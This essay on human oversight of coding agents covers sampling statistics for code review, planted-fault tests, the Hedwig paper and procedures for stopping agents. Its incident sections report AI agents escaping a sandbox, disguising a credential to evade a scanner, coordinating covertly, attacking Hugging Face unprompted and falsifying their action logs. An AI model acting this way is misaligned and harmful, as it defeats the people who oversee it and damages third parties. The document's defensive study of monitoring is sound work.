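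How many clean checks are enough depends on how low a fault rate the team wants to be sure of. Let p be the true share of faulty items. If faults are independent and the engineer spots every one, the chance that n items in a row are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the fault rate at which such a clean run would happen only one time in 20:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

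*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses the same formula for small medical studies in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. Once n is above about 30, the result is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean checks | Upper bound on the fault rate | Working days at 20 checks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1 |
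| 60 | 4.9% | 3 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 15 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 |

If 300 checks find no faults, they support the claim that fewer than 1 per cent of items are faulty, but not that the rate is zero. A single fault raises the upper bound on the fault rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of checks, so the team would then need about 475 checks to support the same claim.

### Twenty library updates a day

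Suppose 20 of the invented team's 60 daily pull requests are dependency updates, which move the product to newer versions of libraries it already uses. An engineer needs five minutes to check each one, so all 20 take 100 of the 180 minutes available for code review. The remaining 80 minutes allow only four full reviews of 20 minutes each, but about five pull requests a day need one. The orchestrator therefore has to assign fewer tasks that touch payments during these three weeks.

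After 15 clean days, the team has completed its 300 checks. Suppose a bad update costs $800 on average to trace and reverse. Each check now prevents an expected loss of at most 1 per cent of that, or $8, but costs $8.33 of the engineer's time, so checking every update is no longer worth the cost.

The team still needs some warning if the updates get worse, so it turns to review sampling and checks one in five. Software chooses them at random when they arrive. Four checks take 20 minutes and free 80, enough for four more full reviews. (On days with a production migration the team is still about 20 minutes short, and some of the trying-out of new features has to wait.)

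If the fault rate rises to 5 per cent, one faulty update arrives each day, and it has a one in five chance of being sampled. The team therefore waits about five days on average to sample its first fault. About five faulty updates arrive in that time, and four of them merge. About one time in eight, the team would wait more than ten days.

Four merged faults at $800 each cost $3,200. Sampling saves 80 minutes a day, worth $133, so it makes up that loss in 24 working days. On these numbers, sampling is the better choice unless the updates deteriorate like this more than about once every five weeks.

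A team also shouldn't rely on sampling to detect problems caused by changes it already knows about. In this example, if the faults came from a new model, restoring full checks when the team switched to it would probably expose the problem the same day.

### Where a clean record misleads

The 3/n rule does not help with rare disasters. If one library update in 10,000 contains malicious code, there is a 97 per cent chance that 300 updates will all be clean. To support a bound of one in 10,000, the team would need 30,000 clean checks, or six years of updates. By the cost rule, an engineer should review production migrations if more than one in 2,000 is faulty. Ruling that out would take 6,000 clean migrations, or 24 years at one every working day. The team cannot realistically build a record that would justify dropping the review, so the team should keep reviewing migrations and limit the damage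 a bad one can do.

A clean record also shows only that nobody noticed a fault. If the engineer catches half of the faulty updates, 300 clean checks support only the claim that fewer than 2 per cent of updates are faulty. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the search was, and how many patients it covered for how long, whenever a study reports no harm. The same questions apply to code. A fault in how a library handles the last day of the month may not appear in an update that has run for only a week, so perhaps an update should count as clean only after a month in use.

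A reviewer who misses every fault will also have a record free of faults. Her checks would then be worthless, as calculated, but the remedy is to improve them, for example by running the update against a copy of the system.

A new model makes the old record much less useful, because the calculation assumes that every item came from the same process. The team has to restart the count, which takes another 15 days for library updates. If it can, it should keep each class of task on a fixed model version, so that a supplier's upgrade doesn't change the process unnoticed. New tools, permissions or instructions raise the same problem to a lesser degree.

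If the team restarts the count after every fault, a class of updates can pass without improving. A class in which 1 per cent of updates are faulty has only a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 checks in a row, but with repeated restarts it will eventually pass, after 97 working days on average. After a serious fault, the engineer should therefore find and fix the cause before a new count begins.

### Rules from factory inspection

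Manufacturers and their customers have dealt with this problem for decades. In acceptance sampling, an inspector takes a sample from each batch of goods, called a lot, and uses the number of defective items to accept or refuse the whole lot. The main international standard, ISO 2859-1, goes back to MIL-STD-105, a US military standard, as Vandenbemden, in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, recounts. Inspection starts at a normal level and then follows switching rules, which SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* sets out:

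| Change | When it happens |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | The inspector refuses two lots out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | The inspector accepts five lots in a row |
| Normal to reduced | A running score of good results reaches 30 |
| Reduced to normal | The inspector refuses one lot |
| Tightened to no further inspection | The inspector refuses five lots while inspection is tightened |

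The older military rules used a simpler test for reduced inspection, which required ten accepted lots in a row, according to SQC Online's *Switching Between Normal, Reduced, and Tightened Inspection (Military Standard 105E, ANSI/ASQ Z1.4)*.

The current edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), tightens inspection automatically when quality falls but leaves any reduction to the discretion of the responsible authority. Weber and Taneja propose the same asymmetry for agents. The scheme is meant for one producer using one production process, so anyone with several has to apply it to each separately. An agent running on a new model is arguably a new production process. The 2026 edition also allows randomly chosen lots from qualified producers to go uninspected, and Vandenbemden notes that "supplier" in the revised rules includes suppliers inside the same company.

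People have run rules like these for years across many industries, but the particular numbers may not suit software. A factory makes long runs of nearly identical items, while one library update may change a date format and the next may replace the way the product encrypts data. Acceptance sampling also tolerates a certain percentage of defective items. The standard has a separate rule for critical defects, and a payments team needs one too.

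The invented team borrows the structure and treats each day's 20 updates as a lot:

| Level of checking | What an engineer checks | What changes the level |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All 20 updates | Fifteen days in a row without a serious fault, and the owner's approval, lead to sampling |
| Sampled | One in five, chosen at random | One serious fault, a new model, new tools or permissions, or an unfamiliar kind of update restores full checking |
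| Stopped | Nothing, because agents make no updates | Five days with a serious fault during full checking lead here; work resumes at full checking once an engineer has fixed the cause |

To see how strict these rules are, the team can calculate what would happen at different fault rates, assuming the engineer catches every fault she looks at:

| True rate of serious faults | Chance of passing the first 300 checks | Average wait for a sampled fault |
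|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 250 working days |
| 0.5% | 22% | 50 working days |
| 1% | 5% | 25 working days |
| 5% | Practically none | 5 working days |

The rules very reliably keep bad classes out of sampling, but they also often exclude fairly good ones. A class with one serious fault in 200 would usually fail its first attempt, and after it passed, sampling would send it back about every ten weeks. This is a reason to define "serious" carefully. If a misspelt comment counts, no class will qualify for sampling, and the engineers will soon stop following the rules.

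Engineers may also gradually lose skill when they check less. An engineer who checks four updates a day gets less practice than one who checks 20, and she may be worse at it when full checking returns. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends quick review for routine updates and closer scrutiny for changes to areas such as authentication and infrastructure, but says longer-term studies of how AI affects review skills are still needed. It also leaves open whether developers will find ways around such restrictions.

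### Hedwig, an agent that learns when to ask

A team could instead let the agent work out how much oversight each developer wants. Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) present such an agent in *Hedwig*. They first surveyed 21 software engineers who use coding agents. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and 13 worried about subtle bugs getting past review, the most common concern.

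Hedwig first applies fixed rules, such as a ban on writing to a certain folder. If no rule covers the proposed action, a small statistical model scores it using 13 features, including the size of the change, how much of the system it could affect, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. In the demonstration, an action that scored above 0.90 went ahead silently. One between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead but was listed for later inspection, and one below 0.20 made the agent stop and ask. The model updates after every decision the developer makes. The developer can also withdraw trust from one topic, such as changes to an API (the interface through which other programs use the code), without resetting everything else.

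The test of Hedwig used two small programming tasks with 11 file changes. Hedwig received a history of 20 invented decisions by either a cautious or a permissive developer, replayed three times. For comparison, Claude Code received written instructions stating the same preferences. A language model judged which changes each developer would have wanted to see.

| Developer | Agent | Check-ins | Wanted check-ins made | Unwanted check-ins |
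|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Hedwig | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Cautious | Claude Code | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Permissive | Hedwig | 4 | None wanted | 4 |
| Permissive | Claude Code | 0 | None wanted | 0 |

Claude Code missed two changes that its instructions explicitly told it to raise, which is a good argument for enforcing such rules outside the model. But Hedwig asked more often in both cases, which may partly explain its better result for the cautious developer. The researchers ran each condition once, with no real users, and call the evaluation illustrative. They also left out Claude Code's ordinary permission requests, which appear whatever the developer prefers.

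The learned weight on risky types of change seems to have moved in the wrong direction. According to the paper, a positive shift pushes an action towards automatic approval, yet this weight rose for the cautious developer and fell for the permissive one. Either the paper's explanation of the sign is wrong for that feature, or the statistical model learned the opposite of what it should have.

The bigger difficulty is that Hedwig learns what a developer approves, which is different from what is safe. In the paper's example, five approvals on a file of helper functions make later check-ins there less likely. But five checks that find no faults support only the conclusion that the fault rate is below 45 per cent. And if the developer approved those changes without reading them, the agent learns to ask less often for checks that weren't happening anyway. Hedwig also doesn't yet account for whether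 a change can be undone. It could help decide how often to interrupt someone over low-risk work, with the team's own rules still determining when checking may be relaxed for anything that touches payments.

### How OpenAI withdrew a model and brought it back

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) is a rare public account of a company tightening its monitoring and then relaxing it. OpenAI had given some staff limited, monitored access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, and their use revealed behaviour that the tests before deployment had missed.

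In one case, the model was told to post its results on a public benchmark only to Slack, the company's messaging service. It instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which asked for a public pull request on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment that should have blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, an automated scanner blocked the model's attempt to use a credential, and the model disguised the credential so the scanner wouldn't recognise it.

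OpenAI paused access and made four changes before restoring it:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, because the models had become worse at this as the work went on.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole course of a session, since each step can look acceptable when the sequence is not. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.
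- It gave users a better view of what the agent had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access with cautious settings, which it has since tuned to interrupt less. OpenAI knew of no serious circumvention in the several weeks before the post.

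This is close to the procedure the invented team should follow. OpenAI withdrew access because of incidents like these, changed the model and its safeguards, and then restored access only in a limited form. The evidence for restoring it is harder to assess because OpenAI gives almost no numbers. "Considerably more" is vague, and without a count of sessions, outsiders can't calculate how much several clean weeks show. The replay also used situations where the model had already failed, so it is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

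The label "low severity" is also somewhat doubtful. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using, which did no damage because it timed out before it ran. In another, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computing environments, and failed. The invented team should grade a fault by what the action could have done. If it classed near misses like these as minor because nothing happened, its record would look cleaner than it should.

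In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* argued for strengthening monitoring and containment at every stage of training, because the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face and early signs suggested that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. The clean weeks in July had covered one model in limited internal use.

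## Testing whether the oversight works, and stopping the agents

The invented team reduces its checks on library updates after 300 clean results. But its log would show the same 300 approvals if the engineer had clicked through every update without reading it. A checkpoint guarantees only that work stops, and how well the work is reviewed depends on the checker. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers settle for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for instance by treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. When a developer does this, a human checkpoint after the tests adds very little.

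### Five measures of oversight

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on planted faults | What share of known faults a checker stops | The planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Time per decision | Whether anyone could have read the item | A long review may include a phone call, and a short one may be expert |
| Share of requests refused | Whether anyone ever says no | Good work deserves approval, and a target for refusals produces needless ones |
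| Faults found after release | What got past every check | It counts only the faults that somebody noticed, often months later |
| Time from an agent's first wrong act to a person's knowledge of it | How long harm can grow unseen | It leaves out every wrong act that nobody has discovered |

Average review time can hide rushed reviews. If half of the team's code reviews take 38 minutes and half take two, the average is the 20 minutes that a proper review needs. The team should count the reviews that were too short for anyone to have read the changed lines.

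Delays in finding wrong acts have the opposite problem, because one late discovery can sharply raise the average. If the team learns of three wrong acts after one, two and three hours, its average delay is two hours. A fourth that was there all along but comes to light only after 60 days raises the average to about 15 days.

The measures are more informative together. The catch rate on planted faults, combined with the number of real faults the engineers find, gives a rough estimate of how many real faults they missed. Suppose they find six faults in a month of code review and their catch rate is 60 per cent. Then about ten faults reached them, and they missed about four. If only one of those has turned up since release, about three are probably still in the product.

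### Twenty planted faults

Suppose the team adds 20 faulty updates to the 300 real ones that an engineer checks over 15 days. At five minutes each, the faulty updates take 100 minutes of her time, worth $167. She catches 12 of them, so her estimated catch rate is 60 per cent.

Twenty is a small number, and luck could have moved the result a long way. If her true catch rate is d, the chance that she catches exactly k of n planted faults is

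(n choose k) × d^k × (1 − d)^(n − k)

The 95 per cent interval for d is roughly 36 to 81 per cent. If d were at the lower end, she would make 12 or more catches only one time in 40, and at the upper end 12 or fewer would be equally rare. It is therefore very unlikely that she catches nearly everything, but the test can't distinguish a mediocre reviewer from a fairly good one. With 60 catches out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 50 to 70 per cent. A hundred planted faults would take more than eight hours to check, so the team could instead plant 20 a quarter and pool the results as long as the reviewer and the kind of work stay the same.

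The result changes what the clean record means, because the 1 per cent bound assumed that the engineer spotted every fault. If she catches a share d, the rate of faults she sees is only d times the true rate, so

corrected bound = claimed bound / d

With a catch rate of 60 per cent, the bound rises from 1 per cent to about 1.7 per cent. At the ends of the interval, it would be 1.2 or 2.8 per cent. To support the original bound of 1 per cent with a 60 per cent catch rate, she would need 500 clean checks, which would take 25 working days instead of 15.

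The eight misses are more useful than the percentage. If six of them involved dates, an automated test for dates will probably help more than asking her to concentrate. The team should also record her false alarm rate.

If the team plants the fault before the reviewer agents see the code, the result measures the whole chain of checks. To measure the engineer alone, the team has to plant it after the agents have finished their review.

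### Planting faults safely

A planted fault that reaches customers is a real fault. Anthropic avoided this in its study of 1,053 testers, where approving the planted command had no effect. Code review needs more preparation, and the invented team follows these rules:

- **The fault is harmless even if it escapes.** It might miscalculate midnight in code that handles only test accounts. The team never plants one in a live migration.
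- **The reviewer sees a copy.** Software adds the fault to a copy of the pull request and always merges the original, whatever the engineer decides.
- **One engineer keeps the list.** She isn't under test that month. The release software also reads the list and refuses to release anything until she has confirmed that every planted fault is gone.
- **Reviewers know that tests occur.** They don't know when. The software tells them immediately after each decision, before their objection reaches a worker agent that would try to repair a fault that doesn't exist.
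- **Nobody uses the results to rank engineers.** Otherwise, reviewers will protect their scores by refusing anything unusual.

Knowing about the tests may make reviewers more careful. This is welcome, but the measured catch rate may not last if the tests end. Reviewers may also look harder if planted faults are much more common than real ones, so the team should plant them sparingly.

The same method can test alarms. A worker could ask to change a dummy database that looks like the live one, and the team could time how long the alarm takes to reach the engineer on duty. This measures the delay without relying on which real accidents happened to be discovered.

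### The skill to take over

An engineer who spots a fault may still be unable to fix it without the agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automation contributes to this. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, including the hardest interventions. Taking over an industrial process requires manual skill to stabilise it and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault, but people get less practice under automation, and unused skills deteriorate. In the studies the paper cites, experienced operators brought a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while inexperienced ones kept overshooting.

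An expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore have become a beginner again. When she has to take over, something has probably gone wrong already, and she needs to be more skilled than usual.

Bainbridge's argument about diagnosis applies well to the invented team, although she was writing about industrial plants and programming isn't a physical skill. When a fault reaches an engineer at one in the morning, it is one the agents couldn't fix, in a nightly job she has never edited. Unlike the plant operator, she may never have learned to diagnose such faults.

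Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how people acquire such skill in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, the Anthropic trial whose quiz scores Osmani cites. They had 52 mostly junior engineers learn an unfamiliar Python library, and randomly chose who could use an AI assistant. The group with AI scored lower on the quiz and was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill an engineer needs most when she takes over.

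Participants who asked the assistant to explain things scored better than those who had it do the work. But participants chose how to use it, so the stronger learners may have asked more questions. The trial also tested a chat assistant on a short task, so it doesn't show whether experienced engineers lose skill over years of supervising agents.

Researchers have proposed remedies, but the evidence for them is limited so far. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), learners gained 0.56 standard deviations more from an AI tool designed for teaching than from a plain assistant (95 per cent interval 0.10 to 1.05). The tool's advantage over a language model acting as a teacher was smaller, at 0.34, and that interval included zero. The test measured immediate gains among learners, so it doesn't show that working reviewers would keep their skills.

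*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI had made possible for them. It proposes that developers keep learning alongside their agents and write down what they learn as standards for the agents to follow. The advice is sensible, but it is based on developers' own accounts, and the survey didn't test whether their judgment improved.

The hypothetical team would do better to practise diagnosing and repairing faults without agents. Once a month, each engineer could do this with a fault planted in a copy of the payments system. If an engineer's repairs take longer each month, she needs more practice or the code has become too hard to follow.

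### How people learned of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No person had ordered the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

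The technical report from OpenAI shows what people knew at each stage:

| Date | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to an evaluation and advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal service, and took it offline |
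| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
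| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's security software used a language model to separate real signals from noise, and the combination of signals revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face could tell that agents were responsible, but not which model they ran on.

An engineer who checked the logs every Monday would have learned of most of the activity only after it happened. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts roughly 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, 7,677 of them on Saturday the 11th. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours.

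A team should record how soon a person learns of a wrong act, when someone with the authority to stop the agents learns of it, and when the agents stop. OpenAI did fairly well on the first measure in June. The alert on 27 June came within about a day of agents gaining administrator access to the internal service. But the people who saw that alert let the run continue, and the leaders who handled the July outage didn't grasp the significance of the message board. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to identify its own agents.

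OpenAI may have received earlier warnings. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a New York Times report that two employees had e-mailed top executives about poor monitoring of the tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed quickly so that the models could come out on time. The employees are anonymous, but the newspaper saw the messages. The chronology of alerts and decisions comes from OpenAI itself, since METR's investigation didn't cover the company's response.

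OpenAI already had monitors that read the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but it acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they didn't run on these evaluations. The company now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For Astra-class models, it also requires them for all other tool use.

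The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If the responders can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers. The 30-minute rule is probably the most valuable change, because staff now need a good reason to think an activity is safe if they want to continue it, and on 27 June they continued without one.

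OpenAI also claims that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' ability to recognise such behaviour, so the result doesn't show that they would catch unfamiliar behaviour.

Monitors depend on accurate records too. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their actions. The invented team should use software that its agents can't access to record what they do.

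### Who may stop the agents, and how many

On the invented team, any engineer may stop any agent, or all of them, without asking permission or having proof that something is wrong. Suppose a full stop costs $2,000 in delayed work, while a real fault would cost $200,000 and stopping would prevent half of that loss. By the cost rule, an engineer should stop the agents if the chance of a real fault is above 2 per cent. Most stops at that threshold will be false alarms. If managers criticise an engineer for one, she will probably wait longer next time.

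She can choose how much to stop:

| What stops | When to use it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | It keeps trying a blocked action or changes files outside the plan | The orchestrator gives the same task to a new worker |
| A branch of the hierarchy, meaning all work under one plan | Several workers make the same mistake, or the plan is wrong | Other branches already use the faulty code |
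| Everything | An agent has gained access it shouldn't have, or nobody knows how far the problem extends | Ordinary software, such as the nightly job, keeps running and needs its own switch |

If the human overseer isn't sure how much of the system to stop, she should stop more and restart the unaffected parts later. Stopping a branch or the whole system has to begin with the orchestrator, which could otherwise keep starting workers while she stops them. The stop switch must also work without the agents' cooperation and run on a system they can't change.

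Agents are easy to miss during a shutdown. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of models behind the attack, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. The invented team therefore needs a complete list of running agents, taken from the software that starts them rather than from the orchestrator.

### Withdrawing credentials

Stopping a worker doesn't cancel the passwords and keys it was using. Each worker should have its own credentials, limited to one task and valid for perhaps an hour. An engineer can then withdraw one worker's access without interrupting the other 29, and any credential she overlooks will soon expire.

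Revoking credentials may not be enough to stop an agent that has gone beyond its permissions. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials on 5 July, but by 8 July agents had found another way to the internet. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents could also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems.

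After a serious incident, the invented team should remove any accounts its agents created and replace every secret they could have read, even if the log doesn't show that they did. An engineer then tries the old credentials to confirm that they no longer work. She also saves the logs and the workers' copies of the code before anyone deletes them, because the team will need them to work out what happened.

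At this stage, Hugging Face's responders tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. The invented team should choose a model for this work in advance and test it on an old log.

### Making half-finished work safe

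Stopping an agent suddenly can cause damage. If a worker loses access halfway through a migration, the database may be left between two formats. Where possible, the migration should run as a single transaction, which the database either completes or cancels as a whole. Otherwise, the plan has to include a way to undo each step.

Payments are harder because the bank may have acted on an instruction before the stop. The nightly job should record each payment before sending it and again when the bank confirms it. Suppose an engineer halts the job after the bank has confirmed 1,200 of 3,000 payments, with three sent but unconfirmed. Sending those three again could make some customers pay twice, and dropping them could mean someone's rent doesn't arrive. She holds them and asks the bank about them, while the old version of the job sends the remaining 1,797.

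The engineer also blocks merges and releases from the affected branch. She then checks for damage starting from the first wrong act, which may have happened long before anyone noticed it. If a worker went wrong on Monday morning and she finds out on Wednesday morning, about 110 pull requests will have merged without a person reading them. The record of which plan each pull request belongs to might narrow the search to ten, plus any later changes that use their code.

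The feature's named owner decides when work may resume. She starts with one worker and full checking, and adds the other workers once she understands what caused the stop.

### Rehearsing the stop

How often to rehearse is a matter of judgment. The invented team stops one worker every month, a branch every quarter and everything twice a year, and it also rehearses after any major change to the software that runs the agents. Rehearsals use a copy of the system with test payments, and a different engineer takes charge each time. At least one rehearsal a year happens on a weekend without warning, because an engineer who can stop the agents from her desk may not have the right access at home.

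The team records how many minutes pass between the stop command and the last action by any agent, how many withdrawn credentials still work, and how many payments nobody can account for. The last two numbers should be zero. If any agent kept going for more than five minutes, the team finds out which one and why.

Even 12 successful rehearsals in a row would support only the claim that the stop fails less than 22 per cent of the time, by the same calculation as for clean library updates. The nightly job should therefore keep its fixed payment limit, which still applies if the stop fails.
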